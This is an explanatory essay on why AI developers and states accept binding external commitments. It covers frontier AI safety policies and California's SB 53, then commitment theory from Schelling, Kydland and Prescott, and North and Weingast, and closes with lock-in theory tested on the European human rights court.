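# Binding external commitments on AI developers and states: when and why actors accept constraints on themselves

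## What makes a commitment external and binding

An external commitment is a limit on an actor's later choices that someone outside its present leadership can enforce, or must agree to remove. States make such commitments in constitutions and treaties, and companies make them in charters and loan agreements. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have warned that future models could help people build biological weapons or escape human control, and have promised to hold such models back until safeguards are ready. How reliable those promises are depends largely on who outside the company can hold it to them.

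Developers set out most of these promises in frontier safety policies, which are published rules for handling severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, which calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nine of these policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Many of the promises are if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

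### Who can lift the promise

A company might promise to delay a new model if it fails a safety test. xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, contains roughly this kind of test. The policy allows release only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Suppose a company with this rule has a new model that answers 1 in 10. Fixing it will take two months, and a rival plans to release a comparable product in two weeks.

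A promise that the chief executive can lift is a statement of intent, because the person under the most pressure to release the model can waive the rule. Under OpenAI's policy, in the version METR reviewed, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Such a promise can still do some good, since staff build the promised test and plan around it, and critics can quote the promise.

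Whether a commitment is external depends on whose choices it limits. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision on a launch, so the chief executive has to persuade people who may be less attached to the launch date. That constraint is external to the chief executive but not to Naver, because the company is still deciding about itself, and its directors answer to shareholders who want the revenue.

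An outside trust gives some of the power to trustees, who can be people with no financial stake in the launch. The company might need their consent to waive the test, or they might choose the directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. How well this constrains the company depends largely on who picks the trustees and who can rewrite the trust's terms.

When a regulator enforces the duty, no vote inside the company can lift it. A regulator that can block the release can make the two-month delay happen, but if it can only seek a fine, the company may decide to release early and pay.

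The most distant case is a treaty partner. If two governments have agreed to keep models that fail the test off the market, neither can excuse its own company without breaking its word to the other. But the treaty binds the company only through domestic law, which the foreign government cannot enforce. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that standard theories of international relations attribute the persistence of war mainly to this problem: states lack reliable ways to commit to peaceful agreements, even ones they would all prefer.

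Giving outsiders a say in the decision adds people who must agree, but it does not necessarily make the promise harder to break. A commitment can bind without outside enforcement. Leskelä mentions the driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car and can no longer swerve. An external commitment can also bind weakly, as when a regulator can impose only a trivial fine.

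### Ulysses at the mast

The classic example of self-binding is in book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it. On the goddess Circe's advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him hand and foot to the mast. He tells them beforehand to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals to them to let him go, and two of the crew add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

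Ulysses faces what economists call time inconsistency: the plan that is best for him today will no longer look best when he has to carry it out. His remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that makes a later choice impossible or less attractive. Theorists differ over which effect to stress. In Jon Elster's formal definition, as Verbeek (2007) reports it, committing means acting now so that fewer options remain later, as the ropes do for Ulysses. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) requires only that the device make some choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". It places devices on a scale from hard, with heavy penalties, to soft, with nothing at stake except the discomfort of having failed. Nearly all commitments by companies and states work by making a choice less attractive, since a company can usually still release the model and a state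 can usually still withdraw if it will accept the consequences.

Whether the actor keeps the commitment then depends on two quantities. Temptation is what the actor would gain by breaking the commitment when it becomes a constraint. Exit cost is everything the actor would lose by breaking or revoking it, including penalties, lost trust and delay. In an example from Bryan and colleagues, a runner signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of a ten-mile training run. Once she is running, she values the benefit of continuing at B₁ and the cost at C₁, and C₁ is larger, so without the contract she would walk. Her temptation is C₁ − B₁. She keeps running if B₁ + 1,000 > C₁, meaning the exit cost exceeds the temptation. For the company with the failed test, the temptation is two months of sales and whatever lead the rival would otherwise take. That temptation may have been close to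 zero when the company wrote its policy and no such model existed, which is one reason promises of this kind are easy to make early.

An actor also has to anticipate the problem. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people want commitment devices only if they are at least partly "sophisticated", meaning they expect their later selves to choose differently. On this account, a leadership team that sincerely believes it would always delay a dangerous model has no reason to seek a binding commitment.

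Bryan and colleagues deliberately exclude arrangements meant to influence other people. That exclusion cannot work for companies and states, which often bind themselves to reassure an investor or a rival, or to head off a regulator. For them, the term has to cover both restraining oneself and influencing others.

Ulysses' plan depended on his crew as well as the ropes. The crew had wax in their ears, so they did not hear the song that tempted him. Directors whose wealth is in company stock have no such protection, because a launch tempts them for much the same reason that it tempts the chief executive. The crew also had instructions, given in advance, about how to treat a later change of mind, and everyone aboard could recognise when the arrangement was over.

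Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew had a goddess's word for it, but in ordinary cases the later self may know more. Bryan and colleagues note that their runner learns on the road how hard the run is, though she may also have signed the contract because she had forgotten how much running hurts. Her choices alone do not show which version of her was right. Similarly, a company whose model fails a test might find that the test was poor and that half the "restricted" questions had answers in any school textbook. It would then be right to revise the rule, but a company that merely wanted to ship would offer the same explanation. This is an argument for having revisions decided by someone who can examine the claim and gains nothing from the launch, and against rules that nobody can change.

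### Binding oneself and binding successors

Ulysses himself had given the order to tie him to the mast that he later begged his crew to undo. Institutions change hands, so a commitment that outlasts its makers binds people who never agreed to it. Elster, whose earlier work did much to make Ulysses the standard example, came to think that self-binding was the wrong model for constitutions. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves ..." Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and points out that Ulysses also constrained other men by putting wax in their ears.

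The two aims differ in how much freedom leaders give up. Leaders who bind themselves expect their own judgement to fail under pressure, and they give up freedom they would otherwise use. Leaders who want to bind their successors may have full confidence in themselves but worry about the next chief executive or government, and they may give up very little. For example, a founder with a majority of the votes can write a safety rule into the company's charter and still repeal it at will. The rule starts to bind only when the founder's shares pass to other people, so ten years without a violation before then is almost no evidence that it would hold.

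The same rule can bind both its maker and his successors. In a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza describes Persian kings who could not repeal established laws, and other kings who instructed their judges to disobey any royal command that broke the law. An heir who inherits those judges is restrained along with the king who instructed them. Binding an heir raises a problem of legitimacy that binding oneself does not. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Holmes asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people living now. Later owners and employees could ask a similar question of founders who fix an AI company's mission in perpetuity.

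### Five questions to ask of any commitment

How firmly a commitment binds depends on who can change it, how quickly they can do so, what the committed party would lose by changing or breaking it, who would notice a breach, and who can act on it. The table gives typical answers for five legal forms. Details vary considerably by jurisdiction and drafting. The statute row describes one law, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers the largest frontier developers.

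| Form | Who can change it | How fast | At what cost | Who would notice a breach | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The company's leadership | As soon as it posts a new version | Criticism; lost trust among staff, customers and officials | Employees; outsiders only if the company or an employee tells them | No one in court, unless a law or contract backs the policy |
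| Charter provision | Usually directors and shareholders together; sometimes a special class of shares as well | Days in a closely held company, months in a listed one | A contested vote, perhaps a lawsuit | Directors, and shareholders with access to information | Directors and shareholders, in court |
| Contract | Both parties together | As soon as both agree | Whatever the other party asks in return; damages for a breach | The other party, if it has a right to inspect | The other party, in court |
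| Statute (SB 53) | The state legislature; Congress can override it | Usually from the following January | A political fight to repeal it; up to $1 million for each violation | State agencies, if reports are accurate; employees | The state attorney general alone |
| Treaty | The member states together; often one can withdraw alone | Often months of notice for withdrawal | Diplomatic standing; other states may drop the same limit | Other members, through inspection or intelligence | Other members, by protest, sanctions or withdrawal |

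A strong answer in one column does not make up for a weak one elsewhere. A contract with ruinous damages is a weak constraint if the other party cannot find out that the model failed. A published safety policy is usually not a contract, because a contract needs something given in return. Bryan and colleagues note that the law accepts very little, traditionally even a peppercorn, but the public that reads the policy has generally given nothing.

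SB 53 treats a developer as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Even the smallest such developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue, which is small compared with two months of sales. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would also harm the developer.

Speed matters because developers can release several models in the time a legislature takes to pass one bill. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that a quicker route needs something like an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. This slowness protects a statute from sudden repeal but also delays fixes to a bad one.

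People other than those who passed a statute can sometimes undo it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the Trump administration's push for a uniform national AI policy as a threat to California's SB 53. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a company and one agency could set aside some of its requirements by contract.

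A law can also turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But in California the developer still writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. As the law is written, the company whose model answered 1 in 10 restricted questions could raise its limit to 1 in 5, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, and it could not lawfully mislead anyone about its compliance. But no California law, as Moses points out, sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

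## Why an actor gains by limiting its own later choices

An actor can gain by giving up a later choice when other people decide what to do by predicting its behavior. A lender sets an interest rate by guessing whether the borrower will repay, and a legislature may leave an industry alone if it expects the companies to behave. An actor that removes the choice these people fear can get better treatment from them now. A developer that can loosen its own safety limit and explain the change a few weeks later has kept that choice. Keeping more options is usually better for someone whose choices affect nobody else, weakness of will aside. Economists and political scientists worked out this argument between the 1950s and the 1990s, mainly from house sales, public finance and the risk of war.

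### Bargaining with a tied hand

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, because the seller suspects the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. In Schelling's solution, the buyer makes the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

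The forfeit has to exceed what the buyer would gain by paying more than $16,000 instead of walking away. That gain is at most $4,000, so a forfeit of $5,000 rules out every price above $16,000. If the forfeit were only $2,000, the buyer would still pay up to $18,000, and a seller who knew this could hold out for that price.

If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has made what Schelling calls a "needless surrender of flexibility" and may lose the house. The seller might also persuade the third party to cancel the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so it would gain from even a small payment to cancel. A bet with many people would be harder to cancel, as would a deal with a firm whose business depended on never renegotiating. Similarly, if an investor will waive a company's safety promise for a fee, the company can get out of the promise by paying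 only that fee, however large the penalty in the contract.

A buyer can gain an advantage in bargaining by sending an agent authorized to pay no more than $16,000, provided that the directors who could raise the limit cannot meet for several months. American negotiators have a similar advantage when a law fixes their position and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls seeing this idea applied continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Negotiators can also bind themselves by staking their reputations, but only if outsiders can observe both the promise and the outcome.

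### Time inconsistency without weakness of will

Schelling's buyer gains at the seller's expense, but an inability to commit can also hurt everyone, even people who all want the same thing. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people build anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Announcing in advance that it will never pay makes no difference, because everyone can see that the government will not want to keep its word once the houses exist.

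Ulysses needed ropes because the song would change what he wanted, but this government wants the same things throughout and looks ahead correctly. Kydland and Prescott say that the problem does not come from short-sightedness, or from policymakers being "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. It arises because other people have already acted by the time the government must follow through. The threat not to build dams is useful only while people are deciding where to live, and carrying it out afterwards just leaves their houses to flood.

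Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) the resulting value to society. People choose x₁ partly by predicting π₂. An official who chooses π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as given, and so ignores how expectations of π₂ affected x₁. The best plan made in advance takes that effect into account. The two approaches lead to the same π₂ only if the policy people expect does not affect x₁, or if changing x₁ would not affect S.

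Kydland and Prescott apply the argument to inflation with the equation

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where u is unemployment, x is actual inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is the natural rate of unemployment, and λ is a positive constant. If expectations are fixed, an official can reduce unemployment by letting inflation run above them. But people know that officials think this way and expect the higher inflation, so on average xᵉ equals x and unemployment stays at u*. The country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs. It would have done better with officials who had no choice but to keep prices stable.

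AI companies can face the same sequence when they promise restraint in exchange for something they receive first. Suppose a legislature drops a licensing bill because developers have promised to hold back models that fail safety tests. When a model later fails, delaying its release is as expensive for the developer as ever, but the legislature has already dropped the bill. The developer's leaders may have been sincere when they made the promise. A legislature that understood this would want more than a promise before dropping the bill.

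### How a constrained Crown borrowed more

A king who borrows money faces the same problem, since once he has the money he would rather keep it than repay it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan of about £100,000 that James I of England raised in London in 1617, at 10 per cent for one year. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628, during his son's reign.

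A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this concern for reputation, though sufficient in simple models, fails in the cases that matter most. A king fighting for survival cares much less about his credit in ten years' time, and European states were often at war. A borrower also has less reason to protect his reputation when he finds another source of money. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. An AI company whose leaders think the next release will decide whether it survives has a similar reason to care less about its reputation for caution.

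The constraints came with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people, to change the terms of a loan. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Two kings had lost their thrones in forty years, which made the threat of removal believable. Parliament also earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's borrowing. It would have had to stop payments if the Crown stopped paying interest, so the Crown could not easily default on old loans and still use new ones. In return for its larger role, Parliament voted the Crown enough tax revenue to run the government. This revenue reduced the temptation to default, while the other changes made defaulting harder and riskier for the Crown.

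Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. William could fight a war against France on a scale that earlier kings could not have paid for.

This is a before-and-after comparison in a single country, and other things changed too. The war created much of the need to borrow, and North and Weingast accept that economic conditions contributed to the growth of debt. But they argue that those conditions cannot explain such a sudden rise, and that heavier borrowing would normally push interest rates up. Rates fell more slowly than debt rose. Five years after the Revolution, the Crown was still paying 14 per cent, so lenders seem to have waited to see whether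 the new arrangements would last. A company might likewise have to live with a strong constraint for some time before outsiders trust it.

North and Weingast write that the changes were "forced, often violently" on the Crown. The Stuart kings needed money for most of the century but still resisted limits that would have helped them borrow. Although the case is good evidence that an actor can benefit from being constrained, it is poor evidence that actors will see the benefit and choose the constraint.

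### Temptation and exit cost in numbers

Whether a promise is worth making and whether anyone will believe it are separate but related questions. Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise to delay its next model if the model fails a safety test. If outsiders believe the promise, the company gains 10 now, perhaps through customers' trust or lighter regulation. The model has a 0.25 probability of failing, in which case keeping the promise would cost the company 30 in lost sales. The expected cost is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, so a promise that outsiders believe leaves the company 2.5 better off on average.

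But by the time the test fails, the company already has the 10. It now compares the exit cost with the 30 it would lose by delaying. Outsiders can make the same comparison in advance, so they will believe the promise only if the exit cost is at least 30.

Then a rival appears with a comparable model, and the cost of delay rises to 60.

| | Delay costs 30 | Delay costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if outsiders believe the promise | 10 | 10 |
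| Expected cost of keeping it | 7.5 | 15 |
| Net value of a promise the company will keep | 2.5 | −5 |
| Exit cost needed for belief | 30 | 60 |
| Does an exit cost of 40 hold? | Yes | No |

Competition undermines commitments in two ways here. A company that has not yet made a promise no longer has a reason to make one, because a believable promise would lose it 5 on average. A company that committed itself earlier, with an exit cost of 40 that seemed high enough at the time, will pay the 40 and release the model. Raising the exit cost to 60 would fix the second problem, but a company free to choose would refuse, because keeping the promise would then cost it more than the promise brings in.

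A weak commitment can be worse than none. If the company could exit by paying a fine of 20, outsiders would foresee the breach and the company would gain nothing from its promise. It would still pay the fine a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 5.

The likelihood of failure matters as much as the cost of delay. When delay costs 60, the promise is worth making again if the company can reduce the chance of failure below one in six, for example by doing more safety work before the test. The promise would still need an exit cost of 60 to be credible.

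These figures include only the company's gains and losses. If the model is dangerous, releasing it could do far more than 60 worth of harm to other people. A promise that the company no longer gains from making may therefore still benefit everyone else, which is an argument for imposing the constraint by law.

### Tying hands or sinking costs

Actors can also persuade people without an exit cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a national leader can show that a threat or promise is serious. Leaders who tie their hands create a penalty that they will face only if they fail to follow through, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Leaders who sink costs spend money up front, for example by mobilising troops, and do not get it back whatever they do next.

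A sunk cost persuades others that an actor cares about an issue, because an actor that didn't care would have saved the money. It does not change the temptation to break a commitment or the exit cost. For example, a developer that spends heavily on safety research gives outsiders some evidence about its priorities, but if its model then fails a test, the money is gone whether it releases the model or delays. A developer ties its hands when it signs a contract to pay a large penalty for releasing a failed model. It pays nothing if the model passes or if it keeps its promise not to release a failed one.

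In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. They also never bluff by creating such a cost and then backing down when challenged. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders sometimes do, and treats this as a puzzle for the theory.

Experiments give the theory some support. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how they judged a leader's resolve. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found in a series of experiments that these two mechanisms made a signal more credible only when the costs were high. Low-cost signals of either kind were no more credible than costless ones. For tied hands, this roughly matches the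 numerical example, in which an exit cost below the temptation does not make a commitment believable. However, these experiments measured how people judged a signal, not whether the sender would have kept its word.

Quek also tested reducible costs, which an actor pays up front but can recover by following through. These costs raised credibility even when they were low. An AI company could try something similar by leaving a deposit with an outside body, which would return the money once the company kept its promise.

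### The price of rigidity

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments almost never tie their hands when it comes to war. A government that did so might have to fight what Reiter calls the wrong war, one it would much rather have stayed out of. Governments therefore prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to choose later. On Reiter's account, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. Allowing for that wording, Reiter finds no clear violations of these treaties, but this is weak evidence that they constrained anyone, because their terms left so much room.

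Reiter does not claim that actors always choose flexibility in other areas, where mistakes may do less harm. For an AI company, the equivalent of the wrong war is a false trigger, in which a faulty test delays a harmless model.

The earlier example can include this cost if the 0.25 chance of failure is split into a 0.15 chance that the model is dangerous and a 0.10 chance of a false alarm. Delay still costs 30, so a rigid promise still costs 7.5 on average, but 3 of that comes from false alarms, when delay makes nobody safer. The company could add an escape clause, a term that releases it from the promise under stated conditions, to cover false alarms. Its expected cost would then fall to 0.15 × 30 = 4.5. If outsiders trusted the new promise as much as the old one, the company would be 5.5 better off on average instead of 2.5.

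Outsiders will probably trust a promise with this clause less, because they cannot easily tell an honest use of the clause from a convenient one. If this reduces the gain from 10 to 7, the clause has no advantage, and below 7 the rigid promise is better. If the company itself decides which alarms are false, it saves 30 each time it calls one false, so outsiders should expect it to do so for nearly all of them, which makes the promise worth almost nothing.

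Rigidity can also cause deals to fail. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter and whose signed offers are absolutely binding. The buyer commits to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000 before either letter arrives. They make no sale, although many prices would have suited them both.

Kydland and Prescott favour simple rules, so that everyone can see when an official departs from them, and suggest making the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They propose, for example, that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. This delay removes most of the temptation to change a rule for immediate gain, but it also means flawed rules take longer to fix. The emergency exception leaves open who decides that there is an emergency.

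The English settlement of 1688 allowed faster changes. As North and Weingast point out, the Crown could still alter the terms of its loans in a crisis, but only if Parliament agreed, so it could not decide alone whether its reasons were good enough. The arrangement worked because Parliament represented people who would lose from a default. An outside reviewer with no stake in a launch could play a similar role for an AI company if it could rule within days.

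### A speed limit that a regulator would keep

A rule would be easier to sustain if the people in charge of it never came to want a different one. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for such a rule in a model with one regulator and one firm, which could be an AI developer. The firm's technology is either good or bad, and at the start nobody knows which. In each period the firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale it back down. Scaling up helps society if the technology is good and harms society if it is bad.

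The firm is more eager than society to take the risk, because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is increasing and convex and g(0) = 0. Both sides can learn by scaling up and observing the results, or by waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may know more.

The regulator can set any schedule of taxes or subsidies based on the path the firm takes. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, with no charge at or below the cap and an infinite penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. How quickly the cap rises depends on what the regulator learns.

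Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case than the cap, whatever the firm knows and however large its appetite for risk. If the firm has no private information, the cap achieves the same result as the regulator steering the technology directly, which is the best the regulator can do. If the firm does have private information and goes slower than the cap allows, society does not lose on average, because society would also have wanted to slow down after news bad enough to slow an overeager firm.

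Their second theorem is that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that is also time-consistent. Other policies with the same guarantee might, for example, reward the firm for scaling all the way up to the limit. The regulator would later want to remove the reward, because it discourages the firm from stopping early when it has bad news. The regulator has no such reason to abandon the cap, because the cap already matches what it would choose with the information it has. The government on the flood plain, by contrast, had to threaten to do something it would not want to do.

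In this proof, "time-consistent" means only that no replacement policy would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. A regulator that had become confident about which kind of firm it faced might still prefer another policy.

The main model covers only the value of learning. An extension adds the argument for pacing, or deliberately slowing a technology's growth so that safety work can keep up. In it, a bad technology can become good over time as researchers and institutions find ways to reduce its harms, though this happens more slowly at larger scales. Both results still hold in the extension.

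The theorems solve the regulator's commitment problem but assume that the firm has none, because an infinite penalty makes the exit cost larger than any temptation. In the numerical example, the company abandoned its commitment despite an exit cost of 40 once delay cost it 60. The model also assumes that the regulator shares society's goals and can see how far the firm has scaled up. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them, and they suggest that AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy. The model also leaves out rival firms and countries. A government that feared losing ground to a faster country might want to raise its cap even if it had learned nothing new about the technology's safety.

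## Binding successors: the lock-in theory and its tests

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model stays in office permanently, but real governments lose elections, and some fall to coups. Leaders who like today's rules therefore have reason to worry about who will hold power later. Lock-in theory is the view that leaders accept outside constraints to bind successors they distrust. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, developed it to explain why European governments created a court that could rule against them.

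That court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which governments negotiated in 1949 and 1950 and which came into force in 1953. In most treaties a state gives something up because other states do the same, as when two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods. A government that stops mistreating its own prisoners gets no such return from its neighbours. Private people, rather than other states, bring nearly all cases under the Convention, usually against their own government. After losing such cases, governments have changed their laws on wiretapping, press censorship and the treatment of prisoners.

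### A court as insurance

Moravcsik compares joining a human rights court to setting up an independent central bank. Politicians who may later lose power hand some decisions to a body that their opponents will not control. They give up some of their own freedom of action, which is the sovereignty cost. In return, a later government will find it harder to jail its critics or cancel elections. This was a real concern in 1949, because Hitler and Mussolini had both come to power by constitutional means, at least at first.

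The negotiators thought of the court mainly as an alarm, whose rulings would prompt a country's own judges, members of parliament and voters to act. Few expected foreign governments to remove a dictator. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the Convention's chief French advocate, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international trial had followed the fascists' 1924 murder of the socialist politician Giacomo Matteotti.

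Moravcsik describes the trade-off in words, but it also fits in a short formula. A government accepts the constraint when

q × e × h > s

where q is the chance of a bad successor, e is the chance that the constraint works against that successor, h is the harm it would prevent, and s is the sovereignty cost. The figures below are invented.

| Government | q | e | h | Expected benefit (q × e × h) | s | Accepts? |
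|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established democracy | 0.02 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 5 | No |
| New democracy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Autocracy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 50 | No |

Joining would burden the two democracies equally, and the established one may well have the better human rights record. It refuses because it sees little risk of a bad successor. With these values of e, h and s, a democracy joins only if it puts that risk above 1 in 10. The autocracy refuses because a court that protects dissidents would interfere with how it governs now. Its row probably overstates the benefit of joining, since the successor a dictator fears most may be a democrat, whom a human rights court would hardly hinder.

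The value of e depends largely on how hard it would be for a successor to leave the court. If leaving were easy, e might be only 0.1. The new democracy's expected benefit would then fall to 3, and it would refuse too.

### Who wanted a strong court in 1950

Moravcsik tests lock-in theory against two others. Realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power, expect strong states to push human rights rules on weaker ones through threats or rewards. Ideational theorists expect governments and campaigners in the most democratic countries to persuade the rest. Both theories suggest that long-standing democracies such as Britain should have led the campaign for a strong court. Lock-in theory suggests that new democracies should have led it, while established democracies and dictatorships held back.

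The negotiators argued over two provisions that would give the court its power. Compulsory jurisdiction would require every member state to accept the court's authority. Mandatory individual petition would require every member state to let individuals bring cases. Moravcsik counts a government as a supporter only if it wanted both.

By this measure, all six new democracies supported a strong court: Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany. Among the seven established democracies, only Belgium did, and it changed its position late in the talks. Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden opposed it, though Luxembourg abstained on some of the measures. Greece and Turkey, whose democracies were incomplete, also opposed it.

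Colonial possessions, wartime experience and pressure from great powers do not explain these positions well. Colonial powers split, with Britain and the Netherlands resisting the court and France and Belgium supporting it. Countries that Germany had invaded also split, with Belgium and France in favor and Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands opposed. Moravcsik found no record of a great power threatening or paying anyone to accept the court. The United States took no part in the talks, and Britain opposed the court.

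The pattern is striking, but it comes from only 15 governments, and much depends on how Moravcsik sorts them. He counts a country as an established democracy if its continuous democratic rule began before 1920, and as a new one if it began between 1920 and 1950. France, Italy and West Germany had obvious reasons to fear extremists. In France, for example, the Communist Party had more voters than any other party. Moravcsik gives no similar evidence for Iceland or Ireland, which count as new because of their dates.

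The confidential records are all British. In 1950 the Foreign Office told the Cabinet that the Convention matched existing British law except in a few "comparatively trivial cases", but ministers and officials were still appalled. Lord Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, wrote that any student of British legal institutions must recoil from the draft "with a feeling of horror". One ministerial brief warned that individual petition would invite cases from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told British negotiators to veto mandatory petition even if no other country agreed.

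Britain got both provisions made optional and then signed. It did not want to be the country that refused, and it hoped the Convention would strengthen democracy on the Continent against communism and a revival of fascism. It also sought a clause letting any state withdraw on six months' notice, because ministers foresaw that a later British government might come under pressure to accept the court.

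These papers fit the theory well. The officials said Britain would lose little sovereignty, but they saw no benefit at home because they did not expect a dictatorship there. However, the papers explain only why one opponent, Britain, said no. Moravcsik's evidence for the supporters' motives is mainly speeches to a European assembly in which French, Italian and German politicians warned of totalitarianism. A politician arguing for a human rights court in 1949 would probably have mentioned fascism whatever the private motive.

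What governments did next fits the lock-in theory less well. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, a later study of regional human rights courts, gives the dates when countries accepted the European Court's optional jurisdiction. Denmark accepted in 1953, the Netherlands in 1954 and Luxembourg in 1958, though all three had opposed making it compulsory. Britain followed in 1966. Italy and France, which had argued for a compulsory court, waited until 1973 and 1974. If their governments had badly wanted protection from their successors, they could have had it two decades earlier. Moravcsik accepts that lock-in cannot be the main reason the system grew stronger, because European governments were becoming more confident at the time that their democracies would last.

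### Weak treaties and strong courts

In the early 2000s, Simmons tested lock-in theory on United Nations treaties in *Why Commit?*, and the theory did poorly. Simmons looked mainly at the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers much the same rights as the European Convention but has no court. Simmons scored each country for each year from 1976: 0 for staying out, 1 for signing, 2 for ratifying, and extra points for optional steps such as letting individuals complain to a UN committee.

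In a statistical model covering 2,510 country-years, democracies of every kind committed themselves more than non-democracies did, and the oldest democracies committed themselves most. The coefficient was 1.39 for countries that had been democratic since the First World War and 0.378 for unstable or recently established democracies. Lock-in theory predicts a larger coefficient for the second group. Two other measures, one of political instability and one of recent democratic progress, did not support the theory either. By 2000, nine countries had accepted every optional commitment, including Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which had all opposed a strong European court in 1950.

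The commitments of a country's neighbours were a better predictor, which favours the ideational account. Foreign aid and loans from the International Monetary Fund had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that rich countries buy signatures. Countries that inherited their legal system from Britain were also less willing to commit. Simmons suggests that because judges and lawyers in these systems build law case by case, they are wary of rules written abroad. This could explain Britain's resistance in 1950, but it doesn't explain why the Scandinavian countries resisted too, or why Ireland supported a strong court despite its British legal heritage.

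Simmons found one partial exception among five other UN treaties. For the convention against torture, the coefficient for newer democracies was 0.657, slightly above the 0.551 for the oldest.

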